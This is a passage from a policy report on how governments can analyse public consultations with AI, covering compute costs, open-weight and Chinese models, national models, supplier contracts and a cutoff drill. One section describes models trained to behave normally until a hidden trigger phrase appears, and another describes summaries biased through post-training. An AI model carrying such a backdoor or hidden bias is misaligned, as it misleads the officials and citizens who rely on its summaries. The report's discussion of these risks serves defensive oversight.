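Canada's consultation is large enough to make a useful example. Suppose each of its 64,600 answers has about 200 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That is roughly 150 words. Consult gives the model each response three times, so four readings leave some room:

64,600 × 200 × 4 = 51.7 million tokens

At an assumed reading speed of 2,000 tokens a second, this takes a server 25,840 seconds, or about seven hours. The Portuguese team measured how fast their machine wrote. With 100 people using the 70-billion-parameter model at once, it produced 100 tokens for nearly all of them within 30 seconds, or about 333 tokens a second in total. Reading is normally much faster than writing, because a model can process a whole passage together but has to write one token after another. The measured speed is therefore a cautious lower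 limit for reading.

The sum also leaves out the instructions. To assign themes, the model needs the list of themes with every response, and the list could easily be five times as long as the response. The next table allows 1,000 tokens of instructions for each reading and 100 tokens of output per answer for labels and reasons.

| Work | Tokens | At the assumed 2,000 a second | At the measured 333 a second |
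|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the answers four times | 52 million | 7 hours | 43 hours |
| Reading the answers and instructions four times | 310 million | 43 hours | 11 days |
| Writing labels and reasons | 6.5 million | – | 5 hours |

A full run would realistically take about two days on one machine, and about 11 at worst. Saving the model's work on instructions that don't change, or sending several answers together, would shorten this, while retries and long reasoning before each answer would lengthen it. The audit would add more time. Ten full runs to test the effect of order would take about 20 days at two days each, so a ministry would run that test on a sample or rent extra machines for a week. Most of the work would probably still be staff checking themes.

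These are tiny amounts of computing compared with what a frontier developer uses, but owning the machine can still be expensive. Ten GPUs at an assumed £7,000 each cost £70,000, not counting the rest of the server, electricity and engineers. The UK government reported that Consult cost £240 for about 50,000 responses. At that rate, a commercial model would sort 64,600 answers for about £310, so the GPUs alone would cost as much as sorting about 225 consultations of that size. Renting ten GPUs for two days at an assumed £1 an hour each would cost about £500, but the ministry would again depend on an outside host. A ministry that buys its own server is therefore paying mainly for control, unless many teams share it.

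Extra computing can considerably improve open-ended policy analysis. An official who asks for the best way to fund rural buses wants the model to find considerations that nobody supplied, compare them and notice errors. When Artificial Analysis ran Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest and highest effort settings, the model's score on the index rose from 35 to 58, and its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. The index does not test policy advice, but these results suggest that a ministry with one modest server would lose more quality on advice than on sorting.

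### How far open-weight models are behind

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, had been out for two days and was 177 days behind.

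Other measures give longer gaps. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only hacking and computer security. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the difference between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12, probably more because the tests changed than because open models suddenly got worse. The new version relies more on private questions, which developers cannot have included in training, and the gap was widest on scientific work and expert-level questions.

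Most consultation tools never used frontier models. Canada used small commercial models, and DSIT recorded GPT-4o as Consult's model a year after OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when Meta published it on 23 July 2024, and GPT-4o had come out exactly 71 days earlier. By this general measure, governments have been able to download a model equal to Consult's since 2024. A swap test can settle whether an open-weight model of similar general ability sorts responses equally well.

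The most capable open-weight models need more hardware than the Portuguese system has. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up roughly 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The ten GPUs in Lisbon have 480 gigabytes in total, so it wouldn't fit. A ministry with a machine of that size should compare the models it can run, which are more than 93 days behind.

### The case against Chinese open weights

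The strongest open-weight models come from China. A House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report, published with the House select committee on China, sets out the American case against them and compares them to Huawei's network equipment. That equipment spread because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models are harder to trace than equipment because anyone can adapt and rename them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen by March. A contractor could sell a ministry one of these under a local name, with Alibaba's post-training still in it and possibly the national leanings that researchers have measured in Qwen.

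The committee also warns that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A developer can train a model to behave normally until a certain name or phrase appears. The behaviour would be spread across billions of numbers in the model, and inspecting them cannot currently prove that it is absent. Planted responses might reveal a trigger that is an obvious subject, such as forced labour in Xinjiang, but would hardly ever reveal a secret phrase.

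The possible harm depends on what the ministry lets the model do. A model that only assigns themes, on a machine without internet access, could sort responses wrongly but could not send them to Beijing. A model that can open files, write code or send email could do much more harm. The same concern applies to an American or French model, and outsiders cannot examine a closed model's weights. China's laws and political aims are reasons to suspect its companies more, but they do not show that any particular model contains a hidden trigger.

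The other concern is whether Chinese models will remain available. The committee reports that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", so it is partly an argument for supporting American developers, but its warning about supply still matters to anyone planning to rely on future Chinese releases.

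### The case for them, and Washington's attempts at restriction

A ministry can keep running a model it already holds whatever Beijing, Washington or the developer decides, which no closed foreign model allows. The House committee itself found that American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier, and that the United States lacked a competitive alternative at that price. Ergo appeared 11 days after the report's date, so it is too early to know whether it is such an alternative.

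The US government's actions in 2026 show that future supply is uncertain and that a model is hard to withdraw once people have it. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, the year before. This would effectively have ended American access without a licence. The White House also considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped these plans, but the launch of Kimi K3 in July revived them. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, argued that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors.

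Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* said Washington would almost certainly blacklist some Chinese companies, and reported that Beijing was considering its own export limits. By mid-October, Washington had not blacklisted any companies over the alleged copying of American models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It then took the narrower step of barring federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, in China's state-run Global Times). China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and an abuse of the idea of national security.

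Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that a broad ban would be nearly impossible to enforce against weights that people have already downloaded. A ministry in Wellington or Lisbon with a copy on its own machines could ignore the ban. If the ministry ran the copy in Amazon's cloud, Amazon might have to stop hosting it, and the ministry would need to move it elsewhere.

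Access to later versions is less certain than access to existing copies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that in November the US government and American developers moved against methods that Chinese companies had relied on to build their models. If new releases stopped, a copy from 2026 would slowly become outdated. This would matter little for sorting responses for several years, because each response contains its own facts. It would matter sooner for advice, because the model would lack information about new laws or events unless someone supplied it.

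A ministry that avoids Chinese models altogether gives up less than the political argument implies. The best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one by Raschka's measure, which is a small difference for a task that a 2024 model could do. A ministry can reasonably choose an American or European model for a consultation that concerns China, and use a Chinese model for a second opinion in a consultation on a topic such as bus fares.

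### Matching the arrangement to the work

For the bus consultation, a commercial model in a regional cloud is still good value, because a server bought for that one job would cost far more.

The sanctions consultation, which includes the refugee's account of his old factory, is worth running on the ministry's own machines. An open-weight model that sorts responses slightly less well is acceptable there, especially since there may be only a few hundred and officials can also read them all.

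Unpublished advice is the hardest case because it is sensitive and benefits most from a strong model. A ministry can use a leading closed model for general questions, such as how other countries have funded rural buses, and keep the minister's options and negotiating limits on a local model. This relies on officials to judge each prompt correctly, and they will sometimes be wrong. For a trade negotiation, it is safer to keep everything local and accept weaker drafts, which experienced officials can correct.

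A small ministry without engineers to run a model could share one government service with other departments, as teams in the UK trade department share their machines. Sharing cuts the cost per consultation, but if the service offers only one model, that model's blind spots affect every department. The service should therefore offer at least two models from different developers, which adds little cost when both can run on the same machines at different times.

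## Deciding whether to train a national model

One of the two models in a shared government service could be the state's own. Governments mean different things by a national model. Some train a foreign open-weight model further on local text, some train a modest model from scratch, and a few want to match the best American models. The most expensive of these costs more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

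### What each ambition costs

The table covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Lu and colleagues collected the chip hours for the first four models and the cost for OLMo. The other costs in those rows are the chip hours multiplied by an hourly price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes this price. Epoch AI estimated the figures in the Grok 4 row.

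| Model | What the developer did | Chip hours | Final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-SEA-LION 9B, Singapore | Adapted Google's Gemma | 1,350 | $2,000–4,000 |
| Llama-SEA-LION 70B, Singapore | Adapted Meta's Llama | 76,000 | $110,000–230,000 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, United States | Trained from scratch | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | Trained from scratch | 6 million | $9–18 million |
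| Grok 4, United States | Trained a frontier model | 246 million | $490 million |

Adapting a model takes so little computing that people and data account for most of the cost. Twenty staff at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year, so such a project comes to single-digit millions. Data can cost more than expected. Singapore's team could not find online text about subjects such as rural farming and migrant workers' lives, so it gathered some through field interviews. Copyright owners also raised their prices after well-publicised lawsuits.

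Experiments and failed runs add to the cost of training from scratch. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing used in its final run. For a model like Apertus, that would mean $11 million to $72 million before salaries. Companies spend proportionally more. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024. A government team that follows published methods can skip many experiments, but its inexperience will also add to the cost. Even Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while pre-training its largest Llama 3 model.

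Keeping up with the frontier costs more every year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, while the performance a dollar of chips buys grows 49 per cent a year. Together, these rates imply that training costs multiply by about 3.4 each year, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5. At that rate, a model in Grok 4's position a year later would cost $1.7 billion. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though this presumably includes serving customers. European governments' AI contracts totalled about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

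Training a model to a fixed target costs a state less as chips get cheaper. Hardware improvements alone would cut the cost of repeating the Apertus run by about a third each year.

Staying slightly behind the leaders is also far cheaper than joining them. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in a year, sums a rich mid-sized state could afford. But Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, so part of the saving may have come from copying an American model, which a government could hardly do openly.

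### How domestic the existing projects are

In April 2026 CNAS published an index of sovereign AI projects, meaning government-backed projects with substantial public money and a stated national purpose. The index excludes the United States and China. In April, 31 per cent of the projects disclosed no foreign partner. By the August update, which covers 184 projects, that share had risen to 37 per cent. Four-fifths of the projects with foreign partners involve an American company.

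These percentages probably understate dependence. The index lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model from a group led by SK Telecom, but SK Telecom trained it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model, 14 use Llama. About 40 per cent of model projects train from scratch, and CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) describes all the resulting models as far behind the frontier.

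The European Union's largest plans are for computing capacity. At a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). EUbusiness reported that later that month the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of one gigawatt-scale data centre at $38 billion, roughly the planned cost of all seven gigafactories. The EU is also funding smaller "AI factories", such as a $97 million health centre in Galicia.

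A centre with 100,000 chips, roughly the size the European Commission has in mind for a gigafactory, would be too small to match the American developers but far larger than a mid-sized model needs. It could in principle repeat the Apertus training run in two and a half days. Once such centres are running, a European state that wanted its own model would be short of experts and data more than chips.

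### Four national programmes

#### Switzerland's Apertus

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the Apertus language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how the models were built. Switzerland's recent opening of a public supercomputer with about 11,000 suitable chips prompted the project. The team trained the larger model on about 15 trillion tokens of public text and left out websites that had asked AI developers not to use them. About 40 per cent of the text is in languages other than English. Anyone can download the weights and inspect the training data and code.

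Estimates of how far the Swiss model Apertus trails the best models vary. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, which sells tools built on Apertus, thinks the first version was about two years behind the best American models, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Martin Jaggi, who co-leads the project, told ti&m, a Swiss IT company, that fully open models were a few months behind open-weight ones, which were a few months behind the frontier. The team's own tests support the larger estimate, since the 70-billion-parameter model scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

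Liip, a Zurich agency, got a more worrying result for consultations when it tested Apertus in a search tool for citizens' questions. Liip cares most about faithfulness, meaning that the sources support every part of an answer. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, was better than the first but still less faithful than commercial models. If a model with this fault summarized a consultation, it could credit the care worker with an argument she never made. Some of the errors came from the search software around the model, so Apertus might do better in a different tool.

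The canton of Ticino has adopted Apertus to translate confidential documents in its own data centre. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) reports that further training raised the small Apertus model's score on a translation test from 90 to 94 per cent, compared with 91.4 for Meta's Llama Scout. Artificialy both built the tool and ran the test, so the result needs confirmation from the hundred or so staff who were due to try it. The Federal Supreme Court and the city of Zurich also have pilots.

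No government body appears to use Apertus to analyse consultations or write policy advice. In 2025, though, the Swiss Federal Chancellery said it wanted a tool to pick out positions and disagreements in consultation responses, which officials read largely by hand. The Chancellery's *Automatisierte Extraktion und Kategorisierung von relevanten Textteilen in Konsultationsprozessen* requires the tool to run on federal servers and rules out online services such as OpenAI's. The nearest existing use is in a newsroom. CSCS (2026) reports that journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use a tool built on Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts and compare politicians' statements with what they later did.

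#### Poland's PLLuM

Poland chose to adapt existing models, training Llama and Mistral models further on Polish text. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs paid about 14.5 million zloty (roughly $4 million) for the resulting family of models, PLLuM, which Polish universities and research institutes released in February 2025. Because of copyright, the versions that companies may use freely were trained on about 28 billion tokens of Polish, compared with about 150 billion for the versions limited to non-commercial use.

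The government intended PLLuM for public administration, including an assistant in its mObywatel app for digital documents and services. This use is closer to Portugal's chatbot than to Consult. No published evaluation appears to cover consultation or policy work.

#### India's Sarvam

India's government pays for shared computing and supports private developers through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.14 billion according to *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025). Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, is the best known of these developers. In 2025 it released an adapted version of a Mistral model, and at the Delhi summit in February 2026 it presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's identity system, agreed in 2025 to use Sarvam's technology for voice services on its own servers.

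No Indian ministry appears to have reported using Sarvam for consultations, although it could help with translation. In 2020 the environment ministry published a draft rule on environmental assessments only in English and Hindi, and the Delhi High Court ordered it to translate the draft into the country's other official languages. A model that reads Tamil or Odia well would also help a ministry understand replies in those languages.

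#### The United Arab Emirates' partnerships

The United Arab Emirates has its own Falcon models, but much of the government's computing comes through American companies. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud cost $3.54 billion, according to CNAS. Oracle operates it with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and the local company G42 provides the underlying infrastructure. Abu Dhabi also works with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 subsidiary, as part of its effort to become an "AI-native" government by 2027.

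In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42, provided that the company met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier removed Chinese equipment to secure American partners. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains that states in such partnerships decide how to configure their systems and which rules apply, while the chips, frontier models and cloud remain American or under American control. The Emirates have bought good technology, but they could still be cut off from it.

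Of the four countries, only the Emirates have announced a large plan for AI in policy work. In April 2025 the cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft and review laws, but the government did not say which model. This work is separate from public consultation, and no published account describes the system summarising citizens' views.

### The choice for a poorly served language

Lu and colleagues propose seven criteria for choosing between buying a model and building one. They advise states short of money or expertise to adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. This advice carries some weight because several of the researchers worked on Apertus or SEA-LION.

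The table applies the seven criteria to a hypothetical state of nine million people whose main language has little text online. The state rents a foreign model that handles formal writing adequately but misreads dialect, which the care worker writes in.

| Criterion | In this state | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Officials want a say in how the model treats national history and minorities | Adapting or building |
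| Privacy and security | An open-weight model on local machines already keeps responses at home | Adapting |
| Cost | Consultations alone need very little computing | Buying, unless other services share the model |
| Economic development | Universities and companies would gain skills | Adapting or building |
| Resources | A few dozen specialists and no large supercomputer | Buying or adapting |
| Language, culture and law | The foreign model misreads dialect and assumes foreign law | Adapting or building |
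| Change over time | Open models keep improving and chips get cheaper | Adapting now, with a later review |

The amount of available text is another reason to adapt an existing model. Suppose the state can lawfully gather 10 billion tokens in its language. That would be 0.07 per cent of the text in a training run the size of Apertus's, which used 15 trillion tokens, so even a model trained from scratch would learn almost everything from foreign sources. Singapore's team adapted Llama with 200 billion tokens. The state's 10 billion would make up 5 per cent of a run that size.

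Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, partly because Llama's licence then prohibited commercial use. When better licences appeared, the team switched to adapting open models. It later reduced its largest model from 70 billion to 27 billion parameters because users in the region could not afford to run the bigger one.

Before adapting a model, the state should test existing ones. Officials can label 400 past responses by hand, including many in dialect, and compare several models' labels with their own. If one model matches those labels about as well as a second official would, the state can use it. If none does, the state can use the labelled responses to test the adapted model. Singapore had to write such tests itself for Lao and Khmer because no good ones existed. Testing also helps the state avoid an expensive failure. New York City spent over $600,000 on its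 own legal chatbot and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice.

If adaptation is worthwhile, the state might budget $4 million for the first version and part of that amount each year after, since the base model will become outdated. Neighbours with related languages could share the cost, an arrangement similar to the pooled regional capability that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. Lu and colleagues also advise agreeing in advance on what would trigger a new decision. In this case, the triggers could be a price rise, a cutoff of access, a much better open model, or a domestic team that has shown it can train small models well.

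### What training from scratch would add

The strongest arguments for a national model are that the state can control post-training, improve performance in its own language, keep the model running whatever a foreign company decides, and open it to public scrutiny. Improving performance in the national language is a legitimate aim even when commercial models already handle that language tolerably. ÖAW's *Ein nicht-englisches KI-Sprachmodell* (2024), a briefing for Austria's parliament, warns that training mostly on English data affects both the quality of a model's output in other languages and the cultural assumptions in its answers.

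Adapting an existing model gives a state most of the benefits of training its own. A ministry that adapts Llama can change its post-training, add local text and keep the result indefinitely. Training from scratch adds full knowledge of the training data, and independence if foreign developers stop publishing weights. But a state can also get full knowledge of the training data by adapting someone else's fully open model. AI Singapore used Apertus as the base for one version of SEA-LION because its researchers could see exactly what data Apertus was trained on. It therefore makes more sense for a few countries to train fully open models that others adapt than for every country to train its own.

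One argument for training a national model still holds. Lu and colleagues warn of "capability debt", the growing cost of catching up for a country whose engineers have never trained a model. Engineers with that experience would also be best placed to examine a foreign model or repair an adapted one. A state can maintain these skills with small training runs, at a fraction of the cost of Apertus.

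Consultations alone cannot justify the cost of training a national model. The UK government puts the total cost of analysing its consultations at £20 million a year, about what a single mid-sized model might cost to develop. A national model makes financial sense only if schools, courts, health services and others use it too, and they may prefer a commercial product, especially if the national model performs worse. If officials find the national model poor, some will quietly paste responses into a better foreign one, and the state will still depend on foreign AI after paying for its own.

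Relying on imported chips is a less immediate risk than relying on a closed foreign model, which its provider could switch off overnight. If the United States stopped exporting chips, the machines already in a national data centre would keep running, probably for several years, giving the state time to find alternatives. The export ban would become a problem when the machines wore out or the state wanted to train a much larger successor.

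### When the government controls the model that summarises its critics

The government that proposed a fare cap has a stake in it that a foreign provider does not, and a national model would let that government shape how the model describes criticism of the cap.

A government could soften criticism in a national model's summaries without explicitly ordering it. If official guidelines tell the people who rate answers in post-training to prefer "constructive" summaries, the model may learn to turn "the cap is useless without a late bus" into "respondents suggested further improvements". This bias would then affect consultations in every department, and later officials would not know where it came from. A centrally trained model might also describe a regional objection in the central government's terms. Singh and Sengupta point out that India's central government owns the AI infrastructure,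 while questions of culture and language often belong to the states.

Governments can already slant a consultation summary through the prompt, the list of themes or the final edit, so a national model would change less than critics suggest. However, an auditor can read a prompt, but would find it much harder to detect a preference spread across a model's billions of weights.

Supporters reply that open data, published methods and independent operators prevent such abuse. Open data helps least, because most of it is pre-training data and this kind of bias arises later. Published methods help more if they include the rater guidelines, sample answers and system prompts, but they make a bias easier to find without removing it. Swissinfo, for instance, headlined another article on Apertus "Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts".

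A national model's independence depends on who funds it as well as who develops it. Researchers at two universities lead Apertus, but the Swiss Confederation funds it, as USI's *Apertus* (2025) notes, and a government that dislikes a model's summaries could cut the budget. National statistics offices have the same problem, since voters use their figures to judge the governments that fund them. Many countries protect their chief statistician by law and fund the office for several years at a time, and a national model's operator could have similar protection. This would not be foolproof, since Greek prosecutors charged the head of the country's statistics office over his deficit figures even though the EU's statistical agency had accepted them.

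Outsiders also need proof that the ministry is running the published model. The developer can publish a checksum, a short code that is calculated from the weights file and changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor can then calculate the checksum of the file on the ministry's machine and compare the two. If the ministry has also released the responses and its prompts, a newspaper or an opposition party can download the weights and produce the summary again, preferably several times. If the responses are confidential, an auditor would have to do this inside the ministry.

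Neither a closed foreign model nor a secret national one allows such a check. The national model's owner also has a stronger motive to tilt the result, so it could be worse than a foreign model for summarising criticism of the government. Even with an open national model, a ministry should run some consultations through a foreign model as well, because the foreign developer has no reason to care whether the fare cap looks popular.

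## Contracts, access agreements and a rehearsed fallback

A ministry that uses a foreign model, even just to check a national one, needs a contract with its supplier. A well-written contract can cover the ordinary reasons a model changes or disappears, such as a new version, a takeover or a price rise. It cannot make a company disobey its own government, so the ministry also needs a second model that its staff have practised using.

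### What providers' standard terms allow

A ministry that opens an account online accepts the provider's standard terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to end the agreement immediately if it reasonably believes that serving the customer is "prohibited by applicable law". The company can also suspend the service for that reason, or if a supplier has cut off the company's own access or the service would become materially more expensive to provide. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and restore access, but accepts no liability for any loss a suspension causes.

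Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain contract with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary under Irish law and take disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. This gives them little protection against a US government order, because the contract's reference to "applicable law" is not limited to Irish law and the subsidiary can supply only what its American parent is free to provide.

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is similar. The company may suspend access when the law requires it, without prior notice where reasonably necessary. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI tells the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of leaving. Unless the ministry has its test ready, five days is too short to check whether the new version still reads dialect properly. A customer who leaves may also owe the rest of any minimum spend it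 agreed to.

Both companies cap most other claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At the rate the UK government reported for Consult, sorting the 10,000 responses to the bus consultation would cost about £48. If the ministry used the model for nothing else that year, it could recover at most about £48 on such a claim, even if a fault had given its staff several weeks of extra work.

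### What a public buyer can add

A central purchasing body has more bargaining power than a single ministry spending £48, and can insist on its own terms. EU public bodies can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). A ministry can use these clauses even though they have no official status and a consultation tool probably isn't "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The table compares the clauses with what a consultation needs.

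| Subject | What the EU clauses provide | What a ministry should add |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | New documents after a "Substantial Modification" | Notice of every version change, and the right to keep the old version until the consultation ends |
| Retention | The supplier destroys the buyer's data on request and, if asked, proves it | The same duty for the provider and host behind the supplier |
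| Audit | One a year, or after a Substantial Modification, with access to staff and premises | The right to run tests such as planted responses and publish the results |
| Moving to another supplier | Data in a common file format, and the system's logs at the end | Prompts, theme lists and officials' corrections, plus a set number of days' help |
| Cutoff by a state order | No specific clause | Immediate notice where lawful, a refund of prepaid fees and release from any minimum spend |

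The definition of a Substantial Modification covers only unplanned changes that affect the system's compliance with the clauses or alter its purpose. A supplier could replace one model with its successor and argue that the change did neither, even if the count for evening services fell by half. The clauses come closest to covering a cutoff by requiring the supplier's quality management to include "security of supply related measures", which they don't explain. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the accompanying commentary gives buyers little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract.

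Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written a complete contract, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. It makes the seller's own terms unenforceable if an official has to click "I agree" to them. Otherwise, a click could restore the seller's right to suspend the service without liability. Cloud services run for a fixed term, which only the buyer can extend. The template also has clauses on moving to a new supplier and on changes in who controls the seller.

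A contract of this kind binds only the seller, often a contractor that buys the model on the provider's standard terms. If the provider withdraws the model, the contractor will probably claim force majeure, the usual defence for failures beyond a party's control. After June 2026 a cutoff is foreseeable, so the ministry can rule out that defence by requiring the contractor to keep a tested fallback model.

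Some rules on leaving a supplier already exist. BCLP's *EU Data Act new model contract terms and standard clauses* describes standard terms for cloud contracts that cover switching, continuity during a switch and unjustified one-sided changes. A British government contract published on Contracts Finder, the official procurement site, can run beyond 36 months only if the supplier meets extra requirements for an exit plan. Such terms help a customer take its data away, but the closed model stays with the provider.

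### Agreements between governments and AI companies

Several governments have signed memoranda directly with AI developers. Britain's include DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (both 2025). Both are "voluntary, not legally binding", and neither promises continued access. The Anthropic memorandum lists "securing the supply chain for advanced AI" only as a subject to explore. The OpenAI memorandum mentions "sovereign solutions" to Britain's hardest problems but has no term on what happens if the company has to stop serving Britain.

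The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, ten weeks before the company had to withdraw its newest models. The memorandum is "not intended to have legal effect", and its section on supply chain security deals with forecasts of the infrastructure that AI will need in the region. Canada signed a memorandum with Cohere in August 2025 to look for uses of the company's AI in public services. This memorandum is presumably also a statement of intent, and neither side appears to have announced a guarantee of continued service. Canada needs such a guarantee less, because Cohere is subject to Canadian law.

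The memoranda made no visible difference in June, when, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, British users lost access like everyone else. A memorandum can also deepen dependence. One of Britain's led to work on a GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers, which Anthropic is helping to build. The case for signing is that memoranda require little from a government and give its experts early knowledge of new models. Britain's AI Security Institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain provides for staff exchanges between the institute and its American counterpart. Those contacts might give British officials some warning of a restriction, but no right to an exemption.

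A state that wants guaranteed access to a foreign model has to ask the provider's government, because that government can forbid the company to supply it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend standing assurances like those that states use for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, exceptions for allies, advance consultation and remedies. They also want enforceable guarantees in the packages of chips, cloud services and models that the US government promotes abroad. No government appears to have announced such a guarantee since June, although France sought access through trusted partners.

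The US government would be reluctant to give up its freedom to act on a security threat, and trade agreements usually contain an exception for national security. A request for time to wind down has a better chance. American sanctions often come with a licence that gives customers a few weeks to end their dealings. If export orders on models gave existing public-sector users 30 days, a ministry could finish sorting its consultation responses, which it needs more than permanent access to the newest model.

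### Two suppliers and an open-weight fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The organisation should store the fallback's weights locally, have enough computing power to run them, and regularly test switching its most critical work to the fallback. A cutoff like June's would then limit the organisation's work but not stop it. The US government has adopted much the same policy in NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that directs national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

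A government that buys one model through two clouds still depends on one supplier. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time as its direct customers, because the order bound the company that made the model. An older model from the same provider would have been an adequate fallback that month, but it would not help against sanctions or a bankruptcy.

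Woodward and Rogoyski use "producer states" to mean the United States and China, so the rule about "different producer countries", read literally, pairs an American supplier with a Chinese one. That may be sensible for cyber defence. In a consultation, though, a Chinese online service would bring back the risk of disclosure, and a ministry should not send it the refugee's account of his old factory. The ministry can get most of the benefit by pairing an American supplier with a French or Canadian one, and choosing the fallback from whichever open-weight models pass its tests.

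The fallback must also run on the available hardware. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for its Kimi K3, so a ministry with one modest server could download the model but not run it. Lu and colleagues extend the advice on diversity to chips, energy suppliers and technical experts. If only one engineer knows how to start the model, the fallback may be unavailable when she is away.

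All this would be excessive for a consultation with only 200 responses. A government that runs many large consultations can spread the cost by keeping one fallback for all departments. A second commercial supplier costs almost nothing until someone uses it, because the ministry pays per use.

### The cutoff drill

A drill shows whether the fallback works before anyone needs it. The steps below again use the bus consultation.

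1. Set the longest tolerable interruption. Suppose the government aims to respond within 12 weeks, or 84 days. A 19-day loss takes 23 per cent of that time (19 ÷ 84). If sorting and checking need 21 days, drafting 28, and agreement among ministers another 28, only 7 days are spare. Waiting out a 19-day cutoff would make the response 12 days late.
2. Store the prompts and data in portable form. The responses go into an ordinary spreadsheet format with a number for each, and the prompts, theme list and officials' corrections into plain files outside the supplier's system. Engineers should also look for settings that silently send requests to another model when the first is unavailable. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for these in June, and to record when access stopped and which substitute they used.
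3. Keep a copy of the fallback's weights, its licence and the software that runs it on government storage. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A download site can close as quickly as an online service.
4. Run a past consultation through the fallback, with the usual provider's service blocked. It should be one whose themes people have already checked.
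5. Compare the themes and their rankings with the checked results, by the same methods as in a swap test. The team sets the pass mark beforehand, for example that the three most common themes stay the same and that the fallback finds every view held by more than 1 per cent of respondents.
6. Record who may order the switch, with a deputy and both telephone numbers. When the June letter reached Anthropic, it was 10:21 pm on a Friday in London and already Saturday morning in Wellington.

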